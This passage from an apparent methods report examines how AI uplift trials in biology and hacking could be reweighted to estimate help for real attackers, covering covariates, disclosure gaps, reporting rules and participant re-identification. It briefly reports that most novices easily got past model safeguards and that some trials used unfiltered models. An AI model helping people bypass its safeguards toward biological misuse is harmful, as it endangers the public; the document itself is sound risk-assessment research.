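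In the Active Site trial, reasoning ability barely changed the odds ratio between participants with and without AI, but it was the only baseline trait that clearly predicted success. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation (an odds ratio of 1.91). The volunteers averaged about 115 on a test where the general population averages 100. If attackers had average reasoning ability, success in cell culture would fall from 55% to about 36% without AI and from 69% to about 50% with it. Uplift would stay at about 14 percentage points because both groups' success rates would still be near the middle of the scale.

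The effect would be larger for a harder task. In virus production, 9 of 76 volunteers succeeded without AI and 14 of 77 with it, an uplift of about 6 percentage points. If reasoning ability mattered as much there as in cell culture, uplift for people of average ability would be about 3.5 points. These figures are rough because they treat everyone in a group as having the group's average ability and take a statistically insignificant uplift at face value. They still show why analysts should not discard a covariate just because a test on the odds scale found no moderation.

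### What other trials suggest about experience and AI skill

Studies outside biosecurity disagree about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reviews some research in which AI was a "leveler", helping less experienced workers most, and other research in which it was an "amplifier", helping experienced workers more. One possible explanation is that AI reduces differences in skill when people have a short deadline but helps experts more when time is unlimited. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of a 36-student data science class, also suggests that time limits may remove the advantage of prior technical experience.

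If this is right, a study that lasts a few hours could understate how much AI helps experienced attackers, who can take months. But Active Site's volunteers had eight weeks, and the estimates suggested smaller gains for people with more biology experience. It is still unclear whether experience increases or reduces the benefit of AI in laboratory work.

Differences in task difficulty alone could explain why AI helps experienced people more in some studies and beginners more in others. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.78. On a hard task, where beginners succeed 5% of the time without AI and experienced people 55%, the experienced group gains 13.5 percentage points and the beginners 3.6. On an easier task, where the rates are 55% and 90%, the beginners gain 13.5 points and the experienced group 4.1. An analyst can therefore infer little about growing a virus from a finding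 about experience in customer support unless both studies report success rates for each group in each arm.

The evidence that AI skill matters is more consistent, although much of it is indirect. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either an AI or traditional resources. AI raised average performance, but the gains varied widely. AI interaction competence predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand uses the term for the ability to get useful answers from a model, filter them and check them.

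In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. One of Active Site's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that a trial measures a model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. An attacker who is better at using AI than the participants were might therefore get more help from the same model.

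How much participants used AI is a poor proxy for their skill. Hong and colleagues found that neither the volume of text volunteers exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded significantly predicted success in cell culture. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people making authorized attempts to break into a test computer network. Those who used the AI more tended to score higher, but people with similar usage had very different results.

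Yu and colleagues' design would suit reweighting well. They paired 40 participants, matching them mainly on experience with this kind of testing and secondarily on experience with AI, then randomly gave one member of each pair the AI for eight hours of testing. The member with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and scores averaged 66 with AI and 27 without. Yet the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI. A table listing both kinds of experience and both scores for each pair would let an outsider estimate how uplift changes with experience. With 20 pairs the estimate would be imprecise, but other researchers could add to it.

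### Which traits pass the test

The table applies the three conditions to traits that researchers commonly record or discuss.

| Trait | Likely to change uplift? | Volunteers and attackers differ? | Can an analyst estimate it for attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on experience | Yes | Yes, for many targets | Roughly, from past cases |
| AI skill | Yes | Probably | Poorly, and it changes quickly |
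| Education | Partly, as a proxy for experience | Yes, for many targets | Yes, from past cases |
| Reasoning ability | Yes, in points | Probably | Only by assumption |
| Persistence | Probably | Probably | Only by assumption |
| Motivation | Probably | Yes | In direction, but not in amount |
| Age | Mainly through experience and AI skill | Probably | Yes, from past cases |
| Sex | No clear reason | Possibly | Yes, from past cases |
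| Ethnicity | No clear reason | Depends on the target | Sometimes |

The case for reporting participants' hands-on experience is the strongest. People who disagree about the target population mostly disagree about how much experience attackers have, and a person's experience can often be determined from their work history. Researchers should record experience separately for each relevant technique, because someone may have worked with DNA for years and never kept a cell culture alive.

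Education is easier to find out about than laboratory experience but less informative. A doctorate in physics and a doctorate in virology count as the same level of education, so studies have to report the field as well as the level. Education may add little once an analyst knows a person's laboratory experience, but it is still worth recording because a degree may be all an analyst can establish about some past attackers.

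Skill at using AI probably affects uplift as much as any other trait, but it is the hardest to estimate for attackers. Paskov and colleagues report that users' proficiency varies widely and keeps changing as the technology does. An estimate of attackers' AI skill therefore needs a date, since one made for 2025 may be wrong for 2027. The most useful approach is to calculate uplift separately for low, medium and high skill, without assuming what share of attackers is at each level.

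Nobody has reasoning test scores for attackers, but an analyst can estimate uplift for a group with the general population's average score and compare it with the estimate for a group with the volunteers' average. The analyst can do this only if the researchers used a test with published norms.

Persistence probably matters on long tasks, where people fail repeatedly before they succeed. Hong and colleagues separately report results for the 128 volunteers who met the trial's attendance rule. Their uplift in cell culture was 17 percentage points, compared with 14 for all participants. By subtraction, 2 of 13 people succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without it among the 25 who didn't meet the rule, so all of the measured uplift came from people who kept attending. However, having the AI could itself affect who stays, so attendance is not a baseline trait. A questionnaire given before the trial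 would avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues gave volunteers questionnaires on self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to succeed) and perfectionism, but their published moderator tests cover neither.

An analyst has to take attackers' persistence from the threat model. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the number of people in the AI arm about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the arm would need about 100 people. An analyst who can assume a number to size the AI arm could also assume one for reweighting.

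Reweighting cannot correct for motivation. An analyst can reasonably assume that a serious attacker is more motivated than a paid volunteer, but no volunteer shares the attacker's motive, so there is nobody to count more heavily. Researchers have to address motivation when they design the study. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees recommended hourly pay that suits the participants' skills and bonuses for reaching milestones. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment may attract people whose interest in the money skews how they approach the task. Outsiders need to know what the researchers paid, but they cannot use it to correct the result.

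Age is mostly a proxy for traits such as AI skill and laboratory experience, so if the data include those, a few broad age bands should be enough. Age is still worth recording because Romero-Severson and colleagues raise the possibility that younger people use AI in fundamentally different ways. Sex and ethnicity belong in the baseline table, where they help readers check that the study arms are similar and see who took part. There is no good reason to use them as weights unless evidence shows that they affect uplift, and including them in detailed data makes participants easier to identify.

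For most studies of biological misuse, hands-on laboratory experience and AI skill are the first covariates to include in a cross-tabulation. Field of study, reasoning ability and a baseline measure of persistence come next if the sample is large enough. For hacking studies, experience of breaking into systems would replace laboratory experience.

### When and how to measure them

Researchers should measure covariates before they assign people to arms. Active Site's volunteers completed their baseline surveys in the fifth session, after four sessions of working with or without AI that could have changed their answers. Someone who had just struggled with a chatbot might rate their earlier AI experience differently, and someone who had spent several days on the opening pipetting task might report more pipetting experience. The two arms gave similar answers on average, so any distortion was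 probably small, but similar averages don't rule it out.

If the AI affects participants' answers, people who give the same answer in the two arms are no longer comparable. An analyst who puts them in the same cell would mix the effect of AI with differences between the people. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring experience first, since they needed it to form the pairs.

Measuring a trait late can also leave scores missing. Active Site gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 volunteers took it. Most of the other 26 had probably left the study by then, and people who left rarely succeeded. An analyst who reweights on reasoning ability would have to drop those 26 or guess their scores, and either choice could change the uplift estimate.

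Some recorded behaviour cannot serve as a baseline covariate because access to AI can change it. Hong and colleagues tested whether the number of YouTube searches changed the effect of AI, but having an AI to ask affects how often people search. The number of messages sent to the AI also has no equivalent in the internet arm. Researchers can use these data to study how AI helped, but outsiders should not weight by them.

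The choice of scale also matters. Active Site's biology scale adds up scores from 0 to 6 for each of the trial's five tasks. It works well for comparing the arms, but nobody knows what a past attacker would have scored on it. An analyst could better estimate something concrete, such as how many months the attacker had worked in a paid laboratory job or how many times they had grown human cells. The reasoning test has the advantage of a known average and spread in the general population.

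Studies need to define even simple categories, such as a participant's field. In the main text of Hong and colleagues' paper, 18% of volunteers are from the humanities or other fields outside science and engineering. An appendix table lists 9 of the 153 as non-science, 1 as interdisciplinary and 9 as missing, which together make 12%. The figures may differ because, for example, they come from two survey questions or two ways of coding the answers. But an analyst who wanted to give these people less weight would not know how many there were.

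Shared questions would help most with small samples. If research groups asked about laboratory experience and AI use in the same words, analysts could pool their data and test for effect modifiers with far more people. Pooling four trials of Active Site's size would halve the standard errors of a single trial, provided the tasks and models were similar enough. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* notes that research on expertise lacks a common framework for describing tasks, users and outcomes, which makes its conflicting results hard to explain. Uplift researchers could agree on a short set of questions now, while there are still few studies.

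### The other fields an analyst needs

Covariates are only part of the data. To reweight a study and judge whether the answer makes sense, an outsider also needs the following:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Participant code | Linking results when one person did several tasks |
| Arm, and any departure from it | Comparing people as assigned, and checking for AI use in the control arm |
| Task | Separating differences between people from differences between tasks |
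| Outcome at each stage, with dates and attempts | Calculating uplift for the stage that matters to a given attacker |
| Attendance and date of dropout | Deciding how to treat people who left |
| Missing-data codes | Telling "no" apart from "not asked", "refused" and "not recorded" |
| Eligibility rules and recruitment route | Finding out which kinds of people could not be in the sample |
| Training and pay | Judging how prepared and motivated people were |
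| AI models, tools and safeguards, by date | Knowing what access to AI meant for each result |

Outcomes at each stage can differ from final success. Active Site's AI arm was no more likely to finish the core tasks, but it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analyst worried about a novice with an experienced partner may care most about the early steps. In the Los Alamos pilot, four of five people with AI and three of five without finished the procedure within two attempts, but tests confirmed the intended protein for only three people with AI and two without. Romero-Severson and colleagues print the daily result for each of the ten participants, but their table includes no covariates, so an outsider can't reweight the results.

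Missing-data codes can affect conclusions. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, and METR cites the figure as an example of how volunteers may have underused the models. But the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the researchers couldn't export files from Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all usage. Someone who sent every photograph to Claude would appear in the data as someone who sent none, so the true share could be lower than 40%.

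A data field recording which tasks each participant did would show when groups can't be compared. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people from non-science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did coding and longer problem-solving tasks. Any difference in uplift between the two groups could come from their backgrounds or from the tasks, and reweighting can't separate the two effects. The ten also alternated between working with and without AI, so an analyst needs participant codes to avoid treating repeated results from one person as results from different people.

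How participants were recruited can indicate traits that nobody measured. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees said that some organisations test their own employees or only people with security clearance. An AI company's staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with clearance may know more about the subject. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* points out that researchers know what determined their sample only if they controlled the sampling. When participants volunteer, researchers have to guess, and a record of how each person heard about the study would help them guess more accurately.

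The AI may change during a study. Active Site's volunteers gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. If outcomes are dated, an analyst can check whether successes came before or after a new model became available. The data should also include the models' safeguards, because a model that refuses questions may give less help. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so its results apply to attackers who face no such filters or have bypassed them. Reweighting the volunteers would not show how much uplift remains for attackers still subject to the filters.

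## What do published uplift studies and reporting standards disclose now?

Hardly any published uplift study provides the cross-tabulation outsiders need for reweighting, even for a single trait. Some researchers describe their participants in detail but don't show how each group performed, while others publish every participant's result but almost nothing about who the participants were.

Of the 16 uplift studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to release the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. The studies in the table below therefore probably make the field look more open than it is.

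| Study | People | Traits recorded | Traits in print | Results by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 | Demographics, education, laboratory and AI experience, attitudes, reasoning | Nearly all, by arm | Rough estimates for one trait at a time, in one task |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Self-reported background | Two broad groups, and the education of ten people | By group only, and the groups did different tasks |
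| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | 10 | Not stated | Employer and lack of laboratory experience | None |
| Yu and colleagues (hacking) | 40 | Experience of security testing and of AI | Results of the matching | Only if readers can link the matching to individual scores |
| OpenAI's early experiment | 100 | Level of biology training | Expert or student | Average scores for experts and students |

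### What the Active Site trial did and found

The largest of these studies ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Volunteers worked alone on five tasks for 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes with a pipette and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Hong and colleagues gave volunteers a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Volunteers could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked AI tools in the internet arm, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

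| Task | Successes without AI (of 76) | Successes with AI (of 77) | Uplift in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 | 63 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 14 | 12 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

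Only nine people completed all three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Their other analyses point to a modest benefit. Combining the five tasks, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. Volunteers with AI also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

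Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for how many times as likely "the average novice" is to complete the core tasks with AI. That range reflects chance variation among volunteers like these, most of whom were science undergraduates near Boston. An analyst interested in a different kind of novice could get a figure outside it.

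The low success rates also limit what better disclosure could achieve. If the researchers published the core result by biology training and AI skill, as in the four-cell example, nine successes would be spread over eight cells, which is too few for a precise reweighted estimate however the data were released. Cell culture is the most promising task for an outsider to reweight, because 95 people succeeded at it and 58 did not.

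### What the trial's tables reveal about its participants

Hong and colleagues describe their volunteers more fully than any other researchers in the first table. They report each arm's age, sex, ethnicity, education and field of study. They also give scores for experience with five laboratory techniques, and for attitudes to AI, self-efficacy, perfectionism and non-verbal reasoning. Readers can check that the arms were similar and see what sort of people took part.

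But the tables only describe participants at baseline, so they don't show who succeeded. For example, 7 people in the internet arm and 15 in the AI arm had at least a bachelor's degree. The published totals for cell culture would fit a trial where all 15 succeeded with AI and none of the 7 succeeded without it, but they would fit the reverse equally well. From these tables alone, uplift in cell culture among graduates could be anything from −100 to 100 percentage points.

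The researchers came close to providing what an outsider needs. They published most of the baseline tables twice, once for all 153 volunteers and once for the 128 who met the attendance rule, so a reader can subtract to find the traits of the 25 who didn't. Those 25 were 12 of the 83 women, 8 of the 65 men and all 5 people whose sex is missing from the data, who had probably left before the survey in the fifth session. A third set of tables, for the people who succeeded at cell culture, would have given outsiders the results for each trait separately.

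The nearest substitute is the table of moderator tests, which shows how each of a few traits was associated with success in cell culture in each arm. Combined with the overall success rates, these published figures form a simple model, which gave the earlier estimate that uplift was about 1 point for someone one standard deviation above average in AI experience. A rough 95% confidence interval for that estimate is −22 to 23 points, if the errors in each arm's average and slope are independent. The table covers only one trait at a time, so an outsider still can't estimate uplift for someone with both laboratory experience and AI skill.

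The baseline tables also omit the distribution of prior AI experience, though they include attitudes to AI, such as how useful and easy to use people find it. An outsider can therefore calculate uplift for someone one standard deviation above average in experience but can't tell how much experience that is. This omission is more serious than leaving out ethnicity would be, because AI skill is one of the two traits that matter most for reweighting.

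The paper's data statement links to an appendix to the pre-registration and to the statistical analysis plan, but lists no data set. A separate statement links to a public code repository that contains a description, a specification of the software environment and instructions for reproducing the analyses. Reproducing them requires participant-level data, but the paper doesn't specify whether the repository includes them. An outsider should check there before asking Active Site for anything. If the repository holds records with covariates, arms and outcomes, most of the limits described above no longer apply.

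Hong and colleagues logged volunteers' attendance, survey answers and task outcomes in a research database, stored their laboratory notebooks, and tracked their use of websites and AI models.

### Individual results without traits

In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten of the laboratory's employees to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days.

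The researchers publish a row for each participant, with a pass or fail for each day of each attempt. They write that one more person in the internet arm succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two in total, but they give the total as three. Readers can resolve this contradiction only by checking the rows, which show that two more people succeeded, so three is correct.

The data rows include no participant traits, and the text describes few. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the participants came from a diverse pool of employees with no laboratory experience, but they don't report anyone's age, education, job or familiarity with AI. Employees of a national weapons laboratory could include physicists, accountants and security guards, and AI might help some of these groups more than others.

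The rows also omit the help participants received. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt. The researchers warn that, partly because of this help, the internet arm's success rate is not a reliable guide to how hard the procedure is. To model an attacker with no expert to call on, an outsider would need to know who received help and at which step.

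Yu and colleagues disclose more. Each of their 40 participants tried to break into an identical copy of the test network. The 20 participants with AI used Claude Code, a programming assistant, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Thirteen of them got into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without AI, an uplift of 50 percentage points. Fifteen people with AI also attacked machines they did not have permission to test, compared with 2 without it.

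One appendix gives each participant's total score and how much of it came from serious or minor findings. Another gives the results of matching the pairs on experience. If the matching results list each pair's experience under the same codes as the scores, an outsider could join the two and estimate uplift at different levels of experience. If they only summarise experience by arm, the scores are no more useful for reweighting than the rows from Los Alamos.

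Unlike biology studies, the same paper includes a survey that could help an analyst choose a target population. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of security testing. Their median hands-on experience was three years, and half had between one and five years. About 95% had used AI tools for testing in the previous year. The respondents are not criminals, and nearly all the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. Still, an analyst who thinks attackers resemble working security testers could start from this published distribution of experience.

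The researchers restrict the raw data to their own team. Caution makes sense because the data include screen recordings and logs of participants' conversations with the AI. But a table of each participant's experience, arm and score would reveal far less than a screen recording.

### Broad groups and unclear counts

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ten people in the "non-STEM" group and the 47 in the science and engineering group did different tasks, so each task's result covers only one group. On a virology test, the non-STEM group scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. On a DNA fragment design task, the science and engineering group scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. On a long virology problem, the same group scored lower with AI (53.4%) than without (58.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

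The sample of 57 people is less varied than its size suggests. According to the study's table of assignments, the ten people in the non-STEM group gave about 390 answers, while the other 47 made about 60 attempts at the longer tasks. Results for the six written tests therefore rest on at most ten participant profiles.

Even the label "novice" is unreliable. An appendix lists the education of the ten people. Most studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, but one had a degree in computer science and was working towards another, and one had studied computer networking. The paper also quotes someone who took one of the written tests without AI and drew on "my past wet lab work". The study defines novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, so this person may still qualify. But an outsider can't tell how many of the ten had worked in a laboratory,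 or how those who had done so scored.

One table also leaves it unclear who counts as a participant. It gives the percentage of participants in each condition who showed certain behaviours, and describes the figures as based on 57 people. The table lists 98.5% of participants without AI as having done independent research, but no group of 57 or fewer people can produce that figure, since 56 out of 57 is 98.2%. All the percentages for the condition without AI fit a total of 68, and all those for the AI condition fit a total of 77. The researchers may have counted people once for each test they took.

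This affects one of the study's best-known findings, that 89.6% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure matches 69 out of 77. If some people appear several times among the 77, the share of individuals who reported no difficulty could be higher or lower. A data file with participant codes would let readers calculate that share.

In its headline result, the study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The study also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. An outsider who read 4.16 as a ratio of success rates would start reweighting from the wrong number.

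OpenAI's early experiment avoided some of these problems with a little planning. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, randomly assigned people within each group to work with or without AI, and gave both groups the same tasks. It reported average scores for each group in each arm, so an outsider can recalculate the average for any mix of experts and students. The experiment is old and breaks down scores by only one trait, but none of the three more recent biology studies in the first table is as easy to reweight.

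### Trials by developers and governments

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices used Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. This result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper also reports that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

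With samples that small, more disclosure would help little. Ten people split across two arms and four combinations of training and AI skill would leave barely one person per cell. Publishing data for each cell would come close to publishing individual records, and the reweighted estimate would still be too imprecise to test a company's conclusion. For trials of this size, a clear description of the participants is probably the most useful thing a developer can release.

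The UK AI Security Institute's best-known result, a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of writing a workable protocol, is a single odds ratio. It implies an uplift of about 15 percentage points if 5% of people succeed without AI, but about 32 points if 50% do. An outsider needs the underlying success rates to express the average uplift in points, and needs those rates by participant profile to reweight it. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report, along with work by Anthropic and Los Alamos, as evidence that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

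### What reporting standards require

Standards are much more likely to require researchers to describe their participants than to release results by profile. A description helps readers judge whether the participants resemble attackers, but outsiders who decide that they don't would need results by profile to correct for the difference.

CONSORT 2025, the current standard for reporting randomised trials in medicine, requires a table of baseline characteristics for each arm. It also requires authors to state where and how others can access de-identified individual data, the data dictionary (a key to what each column means) and the statistical code. Authors who keep the data closed can meet this requirement by saying so. CONSORT does not require outcomes for each combination of traits.

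Hong and colleagues report that their trial satisfies CONSORT 2025, and on baseline characteristics it clearly does. But an outsider can't tell from the data statement whether the participants' records are public, available on request or closed. The researchers could fix this by adding one sentence, without compromising privacy or security.

The 28 criteria in STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, apply to benchmarks, in which a model answers questions without human participants. STREAM's advice on uplift studies is provisional and appears in an appendix, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without releasing anything about the volunteers in its uplift trials. The appendix is still a sensible basis for a future standard because it already covers most of the participant traits that researchers should record.

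The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed tiers for reporting biological safety evaluations, and it includes "participant profiles" in what developers might report. These differ from the profiles used for reweighting. A developer could provide them in a paragraph about who took part, which would not help an outsider reweight the results.

The Forum may achieve more by funding studies than by issuing guidance. It helped pay for the Active Site trial, together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Funders could require grantees to report a table of results broken down by laboratory experience and AI skill, and researchers would know about the requirement before they wrote their consent forms. That seems more likely to change practice quickly than another voluntary checklist.

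### What the law requires

Three sets of rules bear on what developers disclose about dangerous capabilities. None of them gives outsiders a right to participants' results by profile.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists human uplift studies among the methods for evaluating the most capable models. Developers who sign it report their evaluations to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act also lets the Commission, but not independent analysts, request further information from developers, which could include a cross-tabulation.

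California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary can meet these requirements without describing the participants in an uplift study. Developers may also remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

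The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. To replicate an uplift study, another team would need to know how the developer recruited and screened people, so this requirement might have led to better descriptions of participants. It would not have required results by participant profile, and it concerned the records developers keep more than what they publish. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

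These rules apply to companies that develop AI models. Active Site, Los Alamos and Yu and colleagues' institutions ran their studies as outside researchers, so the rules don't require them to publish anything. What those groups can release depends mostly on their funders, their ethics boards and what the researchers told participants during recruitment. At Active Site, an advisory board that included representatives of two funders also assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper's release.

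## Could participants be identified from the released data?

Before researchers publish results by profile, they need to know whether a reader could identify the participants. Removing names is not enough, because re-identification (matching a nameless record to a person) often takes only a few ordinary facts.

Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes a Massachusetts insurance commission that shared medical records it believed were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. Both files included ZIP code, birth date and gender, so anyone with both could match them and attach names to the medical records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Sweeney's estimate that this combination is unique for 87% of the US population.

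A fact can help identify someone if it stays fairly stable, differs between people and is something an outsider could know. The European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit, calls such facts quasi-identifiers. The last condition matters most for uplift studies. A volunteer's laboratory jobs may be on a public CV, and friends know their age and what they study. Hardly anyone else knows their score on a reasoning test, so the score won't help a reader find their record, but a reader who finds the record through other facts will learn the score.

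### Why uplift studies are exposed

Four covariates with three levels each make 81 profiles, or 162 cells across two arms. Active Site's 153 volunteers would average 0.94 per cell. If they fell into the cells at random, about 60 would be alone in their cell. Real volunteers cluster in common profiles, so fewer would be alone, and those who were would have unusual profiles. A full cross-tabulation would therefore come close to publishing one row per person.

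A participant who is alone in a cell may still be hard to identify, because thousands of students around Boston might fit the same profile, and a stranger who didn't know who took part would have to choose among all of them. *Public Release of Clinical Information*, Health Canada's guidance on publishing trial documents, lets companies measure the risk of identification against a larger population, such as everyone in similar trials or in the same area. But a reader who already knows that a particular student took part only has to search the 153 records.

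Many people could know who took part in an uplift study. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a single laboratory, on dates they have published, and advertised at local universities. Volunteers shared a morning or an afternoon session, and the two arms worked in separate spaces. After eight weeks, a volunteer would recognise many of the others and know which arm they were in. Each volunteer also had a pseudonym for study activities, like "Wise Wolf", which others may remember, so a released data file would need new codes.

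The EMA warns that places and dates raise the risk of identification most, because outsiders can often find them easily. Its usual remedies don't work well here. Researchers can't group sites into regions when there is only one site. The EMA also suggests replacing dates with the number of days since a participant started, but Active Site's volunteers all started together, so day 28 was 7 August for everyone. Shifting each person's dates by a random amount would hide the dates better, but an analyst could no longer tell whether a success came before or after a new AI model arrived. A column marking each success only as "before" or "after" would keep that information and reveal much less.

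### How large a group has to be

The standard way to protect people in a table is to make sure nobody stands out. Sweeney defines a release as k-anonymous if each person's information is indistinguishable from that of at least k − 1 others in it. In practice, researchers apply this to the facts outsiders could know. If the smallest group of people who share all those facts has five members, the release is 5-anonymous.

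A companion paper by Sweeney (2002) describes two ways to reach a chosen k. Generalisation replaces a value with a less specific one, such as "under a year" for "seven months". Suppression leaves the value out. Small-cell suppression blanks every table cell whose count is below a set minimum.

Medicines regulators have had to decide what that minimum should be. The EMA advises companies to use a risk threshold of 0.09 for public release. It calculates the risk for a record as one divided by the number of participants who share its quasi-identifiers, and recommends judging the whole release by its most exposed record. Health Canada encourages the same threshold and equates it to a group of 11 patients. (One in 11 is 0.091, so the match is approximate.)

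Neither the European Medicines Agency (EMA) nor Health Canada makes this threshold compulsory, and the EMA accepts others if companies justify them. The EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which cover documents for both regulators, require the risk of identifying participants to be low or very low. Even so, Health Canada does not routinely publish the appendices that list each patient's data. The EMA accepts a higher risk when only approved users can see the data, under contract and with security controls.

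A minimum group size of 11 would permit very little detail in a study of 153 people. If readers might know which arm someone was in, the 76 people in Active Site's internet arm could form at most six groups. Two yes-or-no covariates would make four groups per arm, averaging 19 people each, which could all meet the minimum if they were fairly even in size. Three covariates would make eight groups averaging fewer than ten people, so at least one would be too small. Yu and colleagues' hacking study had 20 people per arm, so neither arm could have been divided. The Los Alamos pilot's ten participants would be too few even as a single group.

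### What reweighting loses

The following table shows an invented study with 80 people in each arm.

| Laboratory experience | AI use | People in each arm | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Occasional | 26 | 2 | 4 |
| None | Daily | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Under a year | Occasional | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Under a year | Daily | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| A year or more | Occasional | 4 | 1 | 2 |
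| A year or more | Daily | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone | | 80 | 13 | 27 |

The smallest group has four people, so the table is 4-anonymous and the highest re-identification risk is 0.25. The researchers could raise the minimum group size to 11 by suppressing the last two rows, but that would remove everyone with at least a year of experience. An analyst worried about skilled attackers would want to weight those people most heavily.

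Suppressing those rows would not be enough if the researchers left the totals in. Subtracting the four visible rows from the totals shows that the hidden rows together contain 10 people per arm, with 3 successes without AI and 7 with it. That group is one person short of the minimum, so the researchers would have to hide a third row or remove the totals.

They could instead merge everyone with any laboratory experience into one category. The smallest group would then have 16 people per arm, but the estimates would change. In the original table, uplift among daily AI users with at least a year of laboratory experience is 50 percentage points (from 2 of 6 to 5 of 6). After the merger, the closest group is daily users with any laboratory experience, whose uplift is 33 points (from 5 of 18 to 11 of 18). An analyst who used that figure for skilled attackers would be assuming that people with a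 few months of laboratory experience gain as much from AI as people with several years.

Suppressing small cells loses less information than it seems to, because a cell too small to publish is usually too small to give a precise estimate. The standard error of the 50-point estimate is about 25 points, so the true uplift could easily be 33. Suppression does more damage when several similar studies exist, because analysts cannot pool the suppressed results.

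Researchers can reduce the conflict between privacy and reweighting by withholding details that reweighting doesn't need. Adding five ethnic groups and six age bands to the invented table would split every cell into 30. If neither trait changes uplift once the other covariates are known, leaving both out makes participants much harder to identify without making the reweighting any worse.

Laboratory experience is too useful to drop, but the researchers could put everyone with at least a year of it in one group, regardless of AI use. That group would have 10 people per arm, and lowering the cut-off to ten or eleven months might add the one more person needed. A better solution is to recruit more people with laboratory experience from the start, which would make each of them harder to identify and the estimate more precise.

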